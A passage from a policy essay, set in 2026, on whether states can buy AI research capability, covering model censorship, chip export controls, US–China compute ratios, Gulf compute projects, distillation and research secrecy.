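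The argument is therefore weak for most engineering and stronger where a finding would show that the government had made a mistake.

### A private model for trusted researchers

A state could avoid many of these losses by restricting the public's chatbots and giving its scientists an unrestricted model. China's rules already allow this, and the Communist Party has long done something similar with news by giving its officials internal bulletins containing reports that the public cannot read.

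Providing a model without these restrictions need not cost much. If the restrictions come from the last stages of training, a laboratory can keep a copy of the model from before those stages, or retrain the restricted model, as researchers did with DeepSeek-R1. If filtering has removed useful training data, the laboratory may have to add the data back or train a second model from scratch. Repeating every final training run would have added less than a quarter to what Z.ai or MiniMax spent on R&D compute, by Denain and Wu's figures, and a state would probably need to repeat only a few. The state would also have to pay for secure computers and for vetting their users.

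A ruler might still hesitate, because the model is a file that somebody could steal and run elsewhere without restrictions. Even if users can't copy the file, they can leak the model's answers. Suppose each user has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking something seriously embarrassing in a given year. With 300 users, the chance of at least one leak is about 26 percent a year, and with 30,000 it is close to certain. Automation makes this risk easier to manage if a few hundred people can direct many machines. But if only those few hundred have access, the rest of the country's scientists will have to use the restricted version.

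Chinese censors appear to worry most about protest, and a few hundred vetted researchers on monitored computers would find it hard to organise a movement. A ruler who cares mainly about preventing protest therefore has a good reason to allow the private model.

Private access would not remove the reporting limit, though. In 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote a private letter to Mao Zedong criticising the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that was causing a famine. Mao dismissed him, and the campaign continued. An official who forwards an AI model's unwelcome report runs the same risk. The ruler could read the model's answers directly, but would still have to be willing to act on them.

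### Limits in democracies

Democracies also have restricted models and private versions for trusted users. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company restricts access because knowledge that helps these researchers could also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. That is a better reason than protecting a ruler from criticism, but honest researchers still lose time and some never get access. A biologist at a small institute may find it harder to qualify than one at a large drug company.

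The biologist can try a competitor's model, run an open-weight one, or publicly complain that the safeguards are too strict. These options help less if every leading company blocks the same work. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's ability to do AI research are harder to justify on safety grounds alone, because they may also protect the company from competitors.

American models avoid some political subjects too. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused more often when the political activity was in China. A study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, found that American models sometimes applied authoritarian countries' speech restrictions to users outside those countries (Fortune, 2026). *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Google's Gemini chatbot refused questions about political figures unusually often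 because of its safety filters.

CrowdStrike suspects that political training damages DeepSeek-R1's unrelated work. It is less clear whether American safeguards have a similar effect. CrowdStrike chose most of the political details in its test because they are sensitive in China. A comparable test of American models would mention virology or hacking in ordinary programming tasks. CrowdStrike did include a laboratory studying coronaviruses, but reported no separate result for it.

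The American government has also made demands about models' viewpoints. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order listed concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which psychologists and sociologists study, among the faults to keep out of models. An official who decides that a research subject is ideological can use a demand for neutrality to discourage work on it.

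The order covers what the government buys, whereas China's measures cover every service offered to the public. But a company may find it cheaper to sell everyone the model it has adjusted for the government. Rohner and colleagues found self-censorship among economists that likewise seemed to spread beyond federally funded work. An American AI company can refuse the contract, challenge the demand in court or publish it, although refusing costs more as the government becomes a bigger customer.

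## Which states have the compute and the models

American companies and their suppliers in allied countries make nearly all the most advanced AI chips. In practice, a state's ability to build up compute therefore depends more on whether the US government will let it buy those chips than on its form of government. This qualifies Premise 3, which says that any state can build up compute, however it is governed.

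### What a buyer needs

A state that wants to run automated researchers on a large scale needs six things.

| What it needs | Where it comes from | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | American designers, mainly Nvidia, and factories in Taiwan | The American government |
| Fast memory for those chips | South Korean and American companies | The American government |
| Electricity | The state's own grid | Its own regulators and voters |
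| Data centres | Builders at home | Planning authorities and residents |
| Money | Taxes, oil or investors | Lenders and investors |
| A frontier model | A few companies, mostly American | The companies and their governments |

American control over chips comes from the supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's chips using equipment from the United States and its allies. The most important machines come from one Dutch company, ASML. The United States could therefore bar TSMC from selling advanced chips to China, and began to do so in 2022. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the controls as weak and easy to get around, but tentatively estimates that they made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies.

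Memory is a separate obstacle for China. An AI chip sits idle unless memory can feed it data fast enough, so the best chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

A state's supply of power and building sites depends mostly on domestic conditions, and autocracies may have an advantage here. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. It calls this lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly limit construction. China has abundant energy, and its officials can clear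 land quickly. Satellite images of Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, show that villages have been cleared for data centres.

A state has to keep buying compute to maintain its share of the world's total, so it needs more money than a single purchase takes. The biggest American technology companies alone will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of US GDP. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a state that bought 1 percent of the world's compute and then stopped would have 0.3 percent a year later and 0.09 percent after two years. A supplier that sold to it once can therefore still cut it off.

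A state that the United States refuses to supply with AI chips can't easily buy them from China instead. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, doesn't have enough chips for its home market. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad.

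### How far ahead the United States is

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of calculations per second by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns against relying on peak speed alone, since a chip with slow memory or poor software may rarely get near it.

Estimates of the United States' lead over China in computing power vary. Parrack puts it at nine to one, while the analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts it at roughly seven to one. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG based on data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, shows the United States with 75 percent of the world's frontier AI compute and China with 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. It shows the European Union, a group of open societies, with less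 than 5 percent, which is less than a third of China's share.

The gap in chip production is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. They worked out how many of Huawei's Ascend chips each source of memory could support:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
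| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

That makes 1.5 million Huawei chips, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the totals are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share is just under 4 percent, or 6 percent at the high end of the estimate.

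Without foreign memory, Huawei would be further behind Nvidia. The full analysis, published by Epoch AI, estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028, Chinese memory factories should have cut Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times, but its better chips will have raised its advantage in compute per gigabyte to 9 times, leaving Nvidia with about 100 times as much compute. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

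The most detailed evidence about a single site comes from Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on the buildings. Because a data centre has to remove all the heat its chips produce, they could estimate from the cooling how much power the chips could draw. They then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips were probably inside, and looked for moving fans and water vapour to tell whether the buildings were operating.

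The Horinger data centre has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion and projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

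These figures differ so much because they measure different things.

| What is compared | American advantage | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in each country | About 9 to 1 | Who uses it, and for what |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | About 25 to 1 | Foreign chips in China, and other companies' chips |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | About 14 to 1 | Every other site |
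| A leading laboratory in each country | About 3.5 to 1 | All other laboratories |

The national ratio is smaller than the production ratio because China's stock includes many foreign chips. Chinese developers have tended to spread their chips over many sites, and at least two other sites may match Horinger. A big site may also serve more than one research project. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

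The laboratory ratio is the most relevant to research, but it does not measure the compute available for research. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, more than any other developer. Only about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to R&D, and the rest served customers. The R&D half is still more than ten times Horinger's entire capacity.

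Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter export controls, publishes some of these comparisons to argue that controls work. Its policy paper cites one estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and another that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. Anthropic's commercial interest in the controls isn't a good reason to reject the 2026 figure, because Epoch AI, which sets out its assumptions, has an almost identical estimate.

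Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years cultivating officials in Washington, Taipei and Beijing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang resigned abruptly on 12 November 2026 amid a scandal.

Some analysts also doubt that the lead will last. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief in Washington that the United States can lock in its advantage. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that Chinese chips and efficient Chinese models could move the centre of AI development to China. The production estimates make this unlikely before 2030, but they are of little use for predicting the decade after.

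### Ways round a shortage

Chinese companies can rent the chips they aren't allowed to buy, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Citing the *Financial Times*, Anthropic says that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia, on chips that the United States won't let them import. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

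There is no good public estimate of how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that remote access has no per-customer cap, even for Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. If cloud providers track their Chinese customers' use, they don't publish it. The national ratio may understate what Chinese laboratories can use, since it can count a chip in Malaysia as foreign even when a Chinese company uses it all day.

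Renting computing power from abroad suits a company training a chatbot better than a ministry designing weapons. The ministry would have to trust a foreign provider with its secrets, and the provider's government could cut off access in the middle of a project.

Smugglers bring in other chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At $40,000 each, that sum would buy 62,500 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 156,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice Horinger's capacity, although the true figure must be lower because a server costs more than its chips.

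Smuggling on that scale is enough to supply a good laboratory, but not to match the United States. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, it would still produce only 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. That memory would be worth more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling that much implausible.

China can also buy some American chips legally. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a slightly older chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire output in 2026.

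Domestic chips are the only source that no foreign government can cut off, but they are held back partly by their software. Epoch AI describes the software developers need to use Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

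That may be changing. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950DT, in Inner Mongolia. Each chip has about half the compute of an H100, so together they would add roughly as much compute as Horinger has now. They would also take up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

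DeepSeek plans to use those chips for inference, not training. Inference often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed. On Epoch AI's assumed prices, a 950DT provides about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but less than a third as much calculation speed. China may therefore find it easier to use its own chips to run many automated researchers than to train better ones.

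### Pooling under state direction

Most American compute belongs to rival companies. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle are the largest owners of Nvidia's chips. A state that could order its own companies to combine their chips might build a bigger research project than any single American company could, even if it had far less compute overall than the United States.

AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced chips, Google about 15 percent, and OpenAI between 5 and 10 percent. If China put two-thirds of its chips into one national project, that project would have 10 percent of the world's total, at least as much as OpenAI. But the group expected the leading American company's share to grow to between 15 and 20 percent, which would give it 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project.

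The newer ratio makes pooling less promising. If the United States still has 75 percent of the world's compute and nine times as much as China, then China has about 8.3 percent, and pooling two-thirds of that would give one laboratory 5.6 percent. If the leading American laboratory has 10 percent of the world's compute, its Chinese counterpart has about 2.9 percent by Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1. Pooling would then nearly double the Chinese laboratory's compute and cut the American lead to 1.8 to 1. If the American laboratory has 15 percent, pooling would cut its lead only to 2.7 to 1.

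Pooling also takes chips away from other work. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*, citing Reuters, says ByteDance has booked half of Huawei's production of Ascend 950 chips, and Alibaba and Tencent have each taken hundreds of thousands. These companies use their chips to serve customers, and the revenue helps pay for more chips. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into R&D and one American laboratory matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China would.

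The chips would also be in different places, which makes it hard to train one model on all of them because they must constantly exchange updates. China switched on a network linking 40 cities in December 2025, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats the claim that it achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is in the business of installing AI hardware, and the claim is about a test network and doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model on it. Automated researchers are much easier to spread out, because copies that have already been trained need to send each other only text and files. China could run half of them in Inner Mongolia and half near Shanghai without losing much efficiency.

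A democracy could also pool its companies' computing power and models. In the Second World War, the American government put physicists from rival universities under a single command to build the atomic bomb, and it could try something similar with AI. An autocracy could probably do this faster and pay the owners less, but it would lose the separate approaches its companies now pursue.

### The Gulf monarchies

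The Gulf monarchies come closest to testing whether a state can buy invention with money alone. They have capital and energy but few researchers of their own and no advanced chip industry. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, writes that they want to develop advanced technology as well as invest in it. It argues elsewhere that abundant energy could make the region a third major centre of compute.

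The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia still need US permission to buy advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, if they met security and reporting requirements. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, each licence covers a little more compute than Horinger has. Because the US government trusts it more than China, an absolute monarchy could get through one licence as much compute as China's leading chip designer took years to assemble at Horinger, one of its main sites.

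The most ambitious project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster planned for Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42 was to build it, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. The UAE's government therefore cannot assign all the compute inside its borders to its own research.

Public rankings greatly exaggerate how much computing power the Gulf has running. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Megaprojects Push UAE and Saudi to Global Frontlines in AI Development* reports a ranking that puts the UAE second in the world and Saudi Arabia third, both ahead of China. The ranking lists the UAE as having more than 188,000 AI chips and 6,400 megawatts of power, or about 34 kilowatts per chip. Horinger's chips use about 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, 6,400 megawatts could run more than four million chips, so the power figure almost certainly includes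 unbuilt data centres.

The Gulf has produced respectable AI models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, and it was briefly among the best open-weight models in the world. In 2025 the city's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model. It built the first version by further training one of Alibaba's open-weight models. This was skilled work, but it was closer to catching up than to frontier innovation.

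The Gulf states also don't seem to be training models on the scale of the leaders. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The database leaves out models whose compute nobody has estimated, and training compute is not the same as invention. But if chips and money had already turned a Gulf state into a leading AI developer, its models would probably appear in the database.

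The lack of frontier innovation from Abu Dhabi and Riyadh so far is weak evidence that states can't buy invention, because the big US chip export licences are only about a year old and good automated researchers are newer still. If either place does produce frontier innovation in the next few years, it will be the best evidence yet that a state can buy invention without an open society or a large scientific profession at home, although it will also have depended on American consent.

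### Compute without the best model

A state with plenty of chips still needs a model to run on them, and companies withhold some of their best models from most buyers. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government outside the programme could not have bought access to the model, even if it owned a data centre the size of Colossus 2.

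Paying to use a model over the internet is easier but gives the buyer less control. The developer keeps the model's parameters, sees the requests, and can limit certain kinds of work, as Anthropic does with AI research on Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China.

Open-weight models give a state more independence, and the best of them are Chinese and run well on American hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. A Gulf state could therefore buy American chips and run a free Chinese model on them.

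That independence means relying on weaker models for research. Wang thinks American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and in Prime Intellect's optimiser contest the best Chinese model finished well behind Fable 5. Because of the parallelisation penalty, a state would need disproportionately more compute to make up for a weaker model, and China is already short of chips.

The supply of free models could also shrink. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open-weight releases and keeping their best models private. A state with no frontier laboratory would then have to get a good automated researcher from an American or Chinese company, unless it stole one or trained its own model on the outputs of a better one.

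## Whether a state with less compute can keep up

Chinese laboratories are the best available test of whether invention depends on compute, because they have far less compute than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Chinese models have stayed fairly close. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025 they trailed the best American models by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

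### The lag that compute alone predicts

A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute does not have to fall further behind every year. If both grow at the same rate, the poorer one reaches each level of ability after a fixed delay:

delay in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor).

The growth factor includes better methods as well as more chips. Training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year, and Forethought uses an estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year. Together these give growth of about 12.7-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold shortage of compute sets a laboratory back about 11 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates a somewhat longer delay of one to two years. With Parrack's 3.5-fold gap between leading laboratories, the delay is only about six months.

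A steady lag of seven months is therefore not evidence that compute is unimportant. But the calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories always have methods as good as American ones, even though they can run far fewer experiments. If they really have only a tenth of the compute, they must also get about 2.3 times as much out of each unit of it.

A state with less compute could try to keep up by inventing more efficient methods, copying other people's, or training on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI points out that these narrow the gap only if they help that state more than its rival. If both become twice as efficient, a state that started with a tenth of its rival's compute can still do only a tenth as much.

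### Inventing better methods

DeepSeek is the best example of a Chinese company that invents. While a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier text, and in a long document these fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses them, so the same chip can handle more work. DeepSeek also invented group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method of training a model by rewarding good answers that takes less computing power than the usual one. The usual method needs a second model to estimate how well the first is likely to do. With GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

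Both inventions save resources that DeepSeek was short of, and shortage may encourage such work. A laboratory with small training runs can also take more risks, because a failed run wastes less compute. Many Chinese laboratories take those risks. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong ones, compared with three American leaders. However, each Chinese laboratory has only a small share of the chips.

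Richer laboratories can run more experiments, and they gain more from inventions that work best at large scale, such as the Transformer. They also pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salary is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI produced the modern Transformer-based language model, the laws that predict how performance improves with scale, and the first reasoning models. Both companies also hired many of the best people, so their record doesn't prove that these ideas came from having more compute. But it gives little reason to think that poorer laboratories invent faster, and Epoch AI suspects that they invent more slowly.

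### Copying other people's methods

Methods spread through papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished product, and knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. Several other laboratories had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released one of them, R1, in January 2025. Training R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 calculations, and a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as many.

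Academics did something similar in biology. They knew only the outline of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, but they built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It probably took less computing power to train but was less accurate, scoring about 80 percent on a test of predicted protein structures where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90.

Even if a laboratory understood a new model completely on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Copying also has not eliminated the cost of experiments for MiniMax and Z.ai, which still spend far more on other R&D compute than on final training runs.

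Rich laboratories copy too. They can read DeepSeek's papers and hire its researchers, and their extra chips let them use what they learn sooner. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach in about two weeks. Copying helps whoever is behind, but Epoch AI doubts that it helps enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

### Distillation and theft

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model can imitate solutions that the stronger model found by trial and error, rather than having to find them itself. DeepSeek showed how well this works when it trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model.

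| Model | Parameters in use at once | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

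The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched R1 on the easier mathematics test but scored about a third lower than R1 on science. A laboratory that judged distillation by the mathematics test alone would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had copied.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities. That would exceed the 2.3-fold efficiency gain that Chinese laboratories need if their compute shortage is tenfold. Distillation is also the only one of the three routes that clearly favours the side with less compute, because a leader has no better model to learn from. But it can't replace all other training, because a reasoning model also has to practise on problems of its own, which takes compute and engineering.

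Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation Chinese laboratories do. Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers, and it has a commercial interest in stopping them. Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which China's laboratories depend. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each was about 10,000 tokens, they would contain 25 times as much text as the R1 examples.

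A state that stole a model's parameters would have a copy as good as the original without paying to train it. It could run the copy the same day if it had the chips. But it would not learn how to build the next model, so it would have to steal again or work out the method itself.

### Ideas or copying

A steady gap fits two explanations. Chinese researchers may have ideas good enough to make up for some of the compute they lack, or they may be copying what American researchers have already discovered with theirs. If they have the ideas, a state can partly replace chips with talent, and its laboratories might one day take the lead. If they are copying, compute still buys frontier innovation, and the follower stays close only while the leader's new inventions keep leaking.

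Cutting off the copying and measuring the follower's own rate of progress would tell these apart. If Chinese models improve more slowly once their developers lose access to American models and methods, and their chip supply has not changed, then much of their progress came from copying. The gap between Chinese and American models is a less reliable guide, because it would also widen if American laboratories sped up by automating their research.

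Chinese models match or beat American ones on some tests but trail on others. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model was level with Claude Opus 4.8 on public mathematics tests. It scored 75 percent to Opus's 87 on a public programming test, and 42 percent to 61 on a private one that CAISI had written. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that its developer, Moonshot, published. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 hacking tasks, whereas the leading American models did so in about 20.

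The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this unevenness. There may also be a simpler explanation, which is that developers train hard for the public tests that customers look at. Either practice would leave a model weaker on unfamiliar work than its best scores imply.

The estimated gap in months also depends on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) got very different estimates for the same model from two popular indexes. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a separate estimate by AISI for hacking skills.

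| Measured by | What they compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

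The newest figures look worse for China. Qi reports that on the latest Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks 12th. The same Kimi model ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis revised the index in late October, adding harder software and science tasks and more private tests. Some of the fall in rank may therefore reflect a gap that the old tests did not detect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts China's lag at up to nine months.

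American companies and officials have begun to cut off the copying. According to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), the White House has issued a memorandum against distillation, Congress is considering bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are coordinating their defences. Anthropic predicts an American lead of 12 to 24 months if the government stops both distillation and evasion of the chip controls. If that lead appears, it will be hard to tell which measure produced it, because Chinese laboratories will have lost access to chips and to the American models they learn from at the same time.

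### Whether the buyer keeps the invention

Every lead in the table is backward-looking, measuring how long ago an American model could do what a Chinese one does now. A state that has paid for an invention cares more about how long others will take to get it. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trends and projected that Chinese laboratories would match Claude Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027. That is nine to 11 months after its release, roughly twice the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3. Anthropic's staff had the model about six weeks before its release, which adds to the gap.

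A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to get further ahead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Once the leader's head start ends, the technology gap, measured in logarithms, changes each year by

*s* × technology gap + *d* × gap in use.

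Here *d* is how much each side learns from using AI, and *s* is the effect of a lead on itself. A negative *s* means that imitation shrinks the lead. If *s* is −0.3 and nothing else affects the gap, it halves about every 2.3 years. A positive *s* means that better AI helps build even better AI. If *s* is 0.5, the gap doubles every 1.4 years.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. In about half of the runs, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share depends heavily on the values Sytsma allowed for *s*, which were spread evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. About 2,500 runs must therefore have started with a positive *s*, meaning a self-reinforcing lead, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, ended with a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which imitation eroded the lead, 82, or about 5 percent, ended with a gap that large. The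 top of the range also assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software survives imitation, which nobody has measured.

The 82 exceptions show how a leader might stay ahead after its ideas have leaked. In 80 of them, the leader used its higher income to buy hardware faster than the follower could. Advanced chips are harder to copy than a training method, which a rival can read about in an afternoon. China has spent years trying to make chips as good as Nvidia's.

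Earlier technological leads did not last, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors, which Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives as examples. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but in 1789 Samuel Slater left for the United States having memorized the design of a cotton-spinning mill. American companies invented the memory chip, but by the mid-1980s Japanese companies were outselling them. These precedents suggest a negative *s* for most technology. They are weaker evidence about automated research, which could improve itself in a way that spinning machines could not.

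For now, Chinese laboratories seem to be neither catching up with American ones nor falling further behind. If the United States used computing power to invent a new AI method, it could expect to have the method to itself for perhaps six months to a year. That lead would be very valuable in codebreaking, but less so in industries that take a decade to adopt new methods.

### What secrecy costs

A leader can keep its inventions to itself for longer by disclosing less about them. Google published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI and DeepSeek both built on it. By 2023 OpenAI would not disclose the size or training method of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. It also hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made it harder to train other models to imitate o1. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most customers and redacted much of METR's evidence about its research.

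Secrecy slows Chinese laboratories, but it also slows American ones, because they can't read one another's results either. Suppose three American laboratories each have 3.5 times the compute of one Chinese laboratory. With the parallelisation exponent of 0.51, if all four shared everything and worked as one, they would progress about 3.5 times as fast as the Chinese laboratory could alone. If they shared nothing and all repeated the same work, each American laboratory would progress 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one. Complete secrecy would therefore put the United States further ahead, because it would cut the American laboratories' speed by nearly half and the Chinese laboratory's by about 70 percent.

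Real laboratories fall between these extremes, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. Polanyi and others credited the inventiveness of open societies partly to the free circulation of findings, and American AI companies are giving some of that up to protect their lead. Outsiders also lose the chance to find the companies' mistakes.

Meanwhile, companies in China, an autocracy, have been publishing more. DeepSeek described its MLA and GRPO methods in public papers. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes China's AI strategy as one of open development and rapid deployment. This openness may not last. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that China's Commerce Ministry has discussed export controls on Chinese models, including open ones, and harsher criminal penalties for distilling them.

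### Inventing first and using widely

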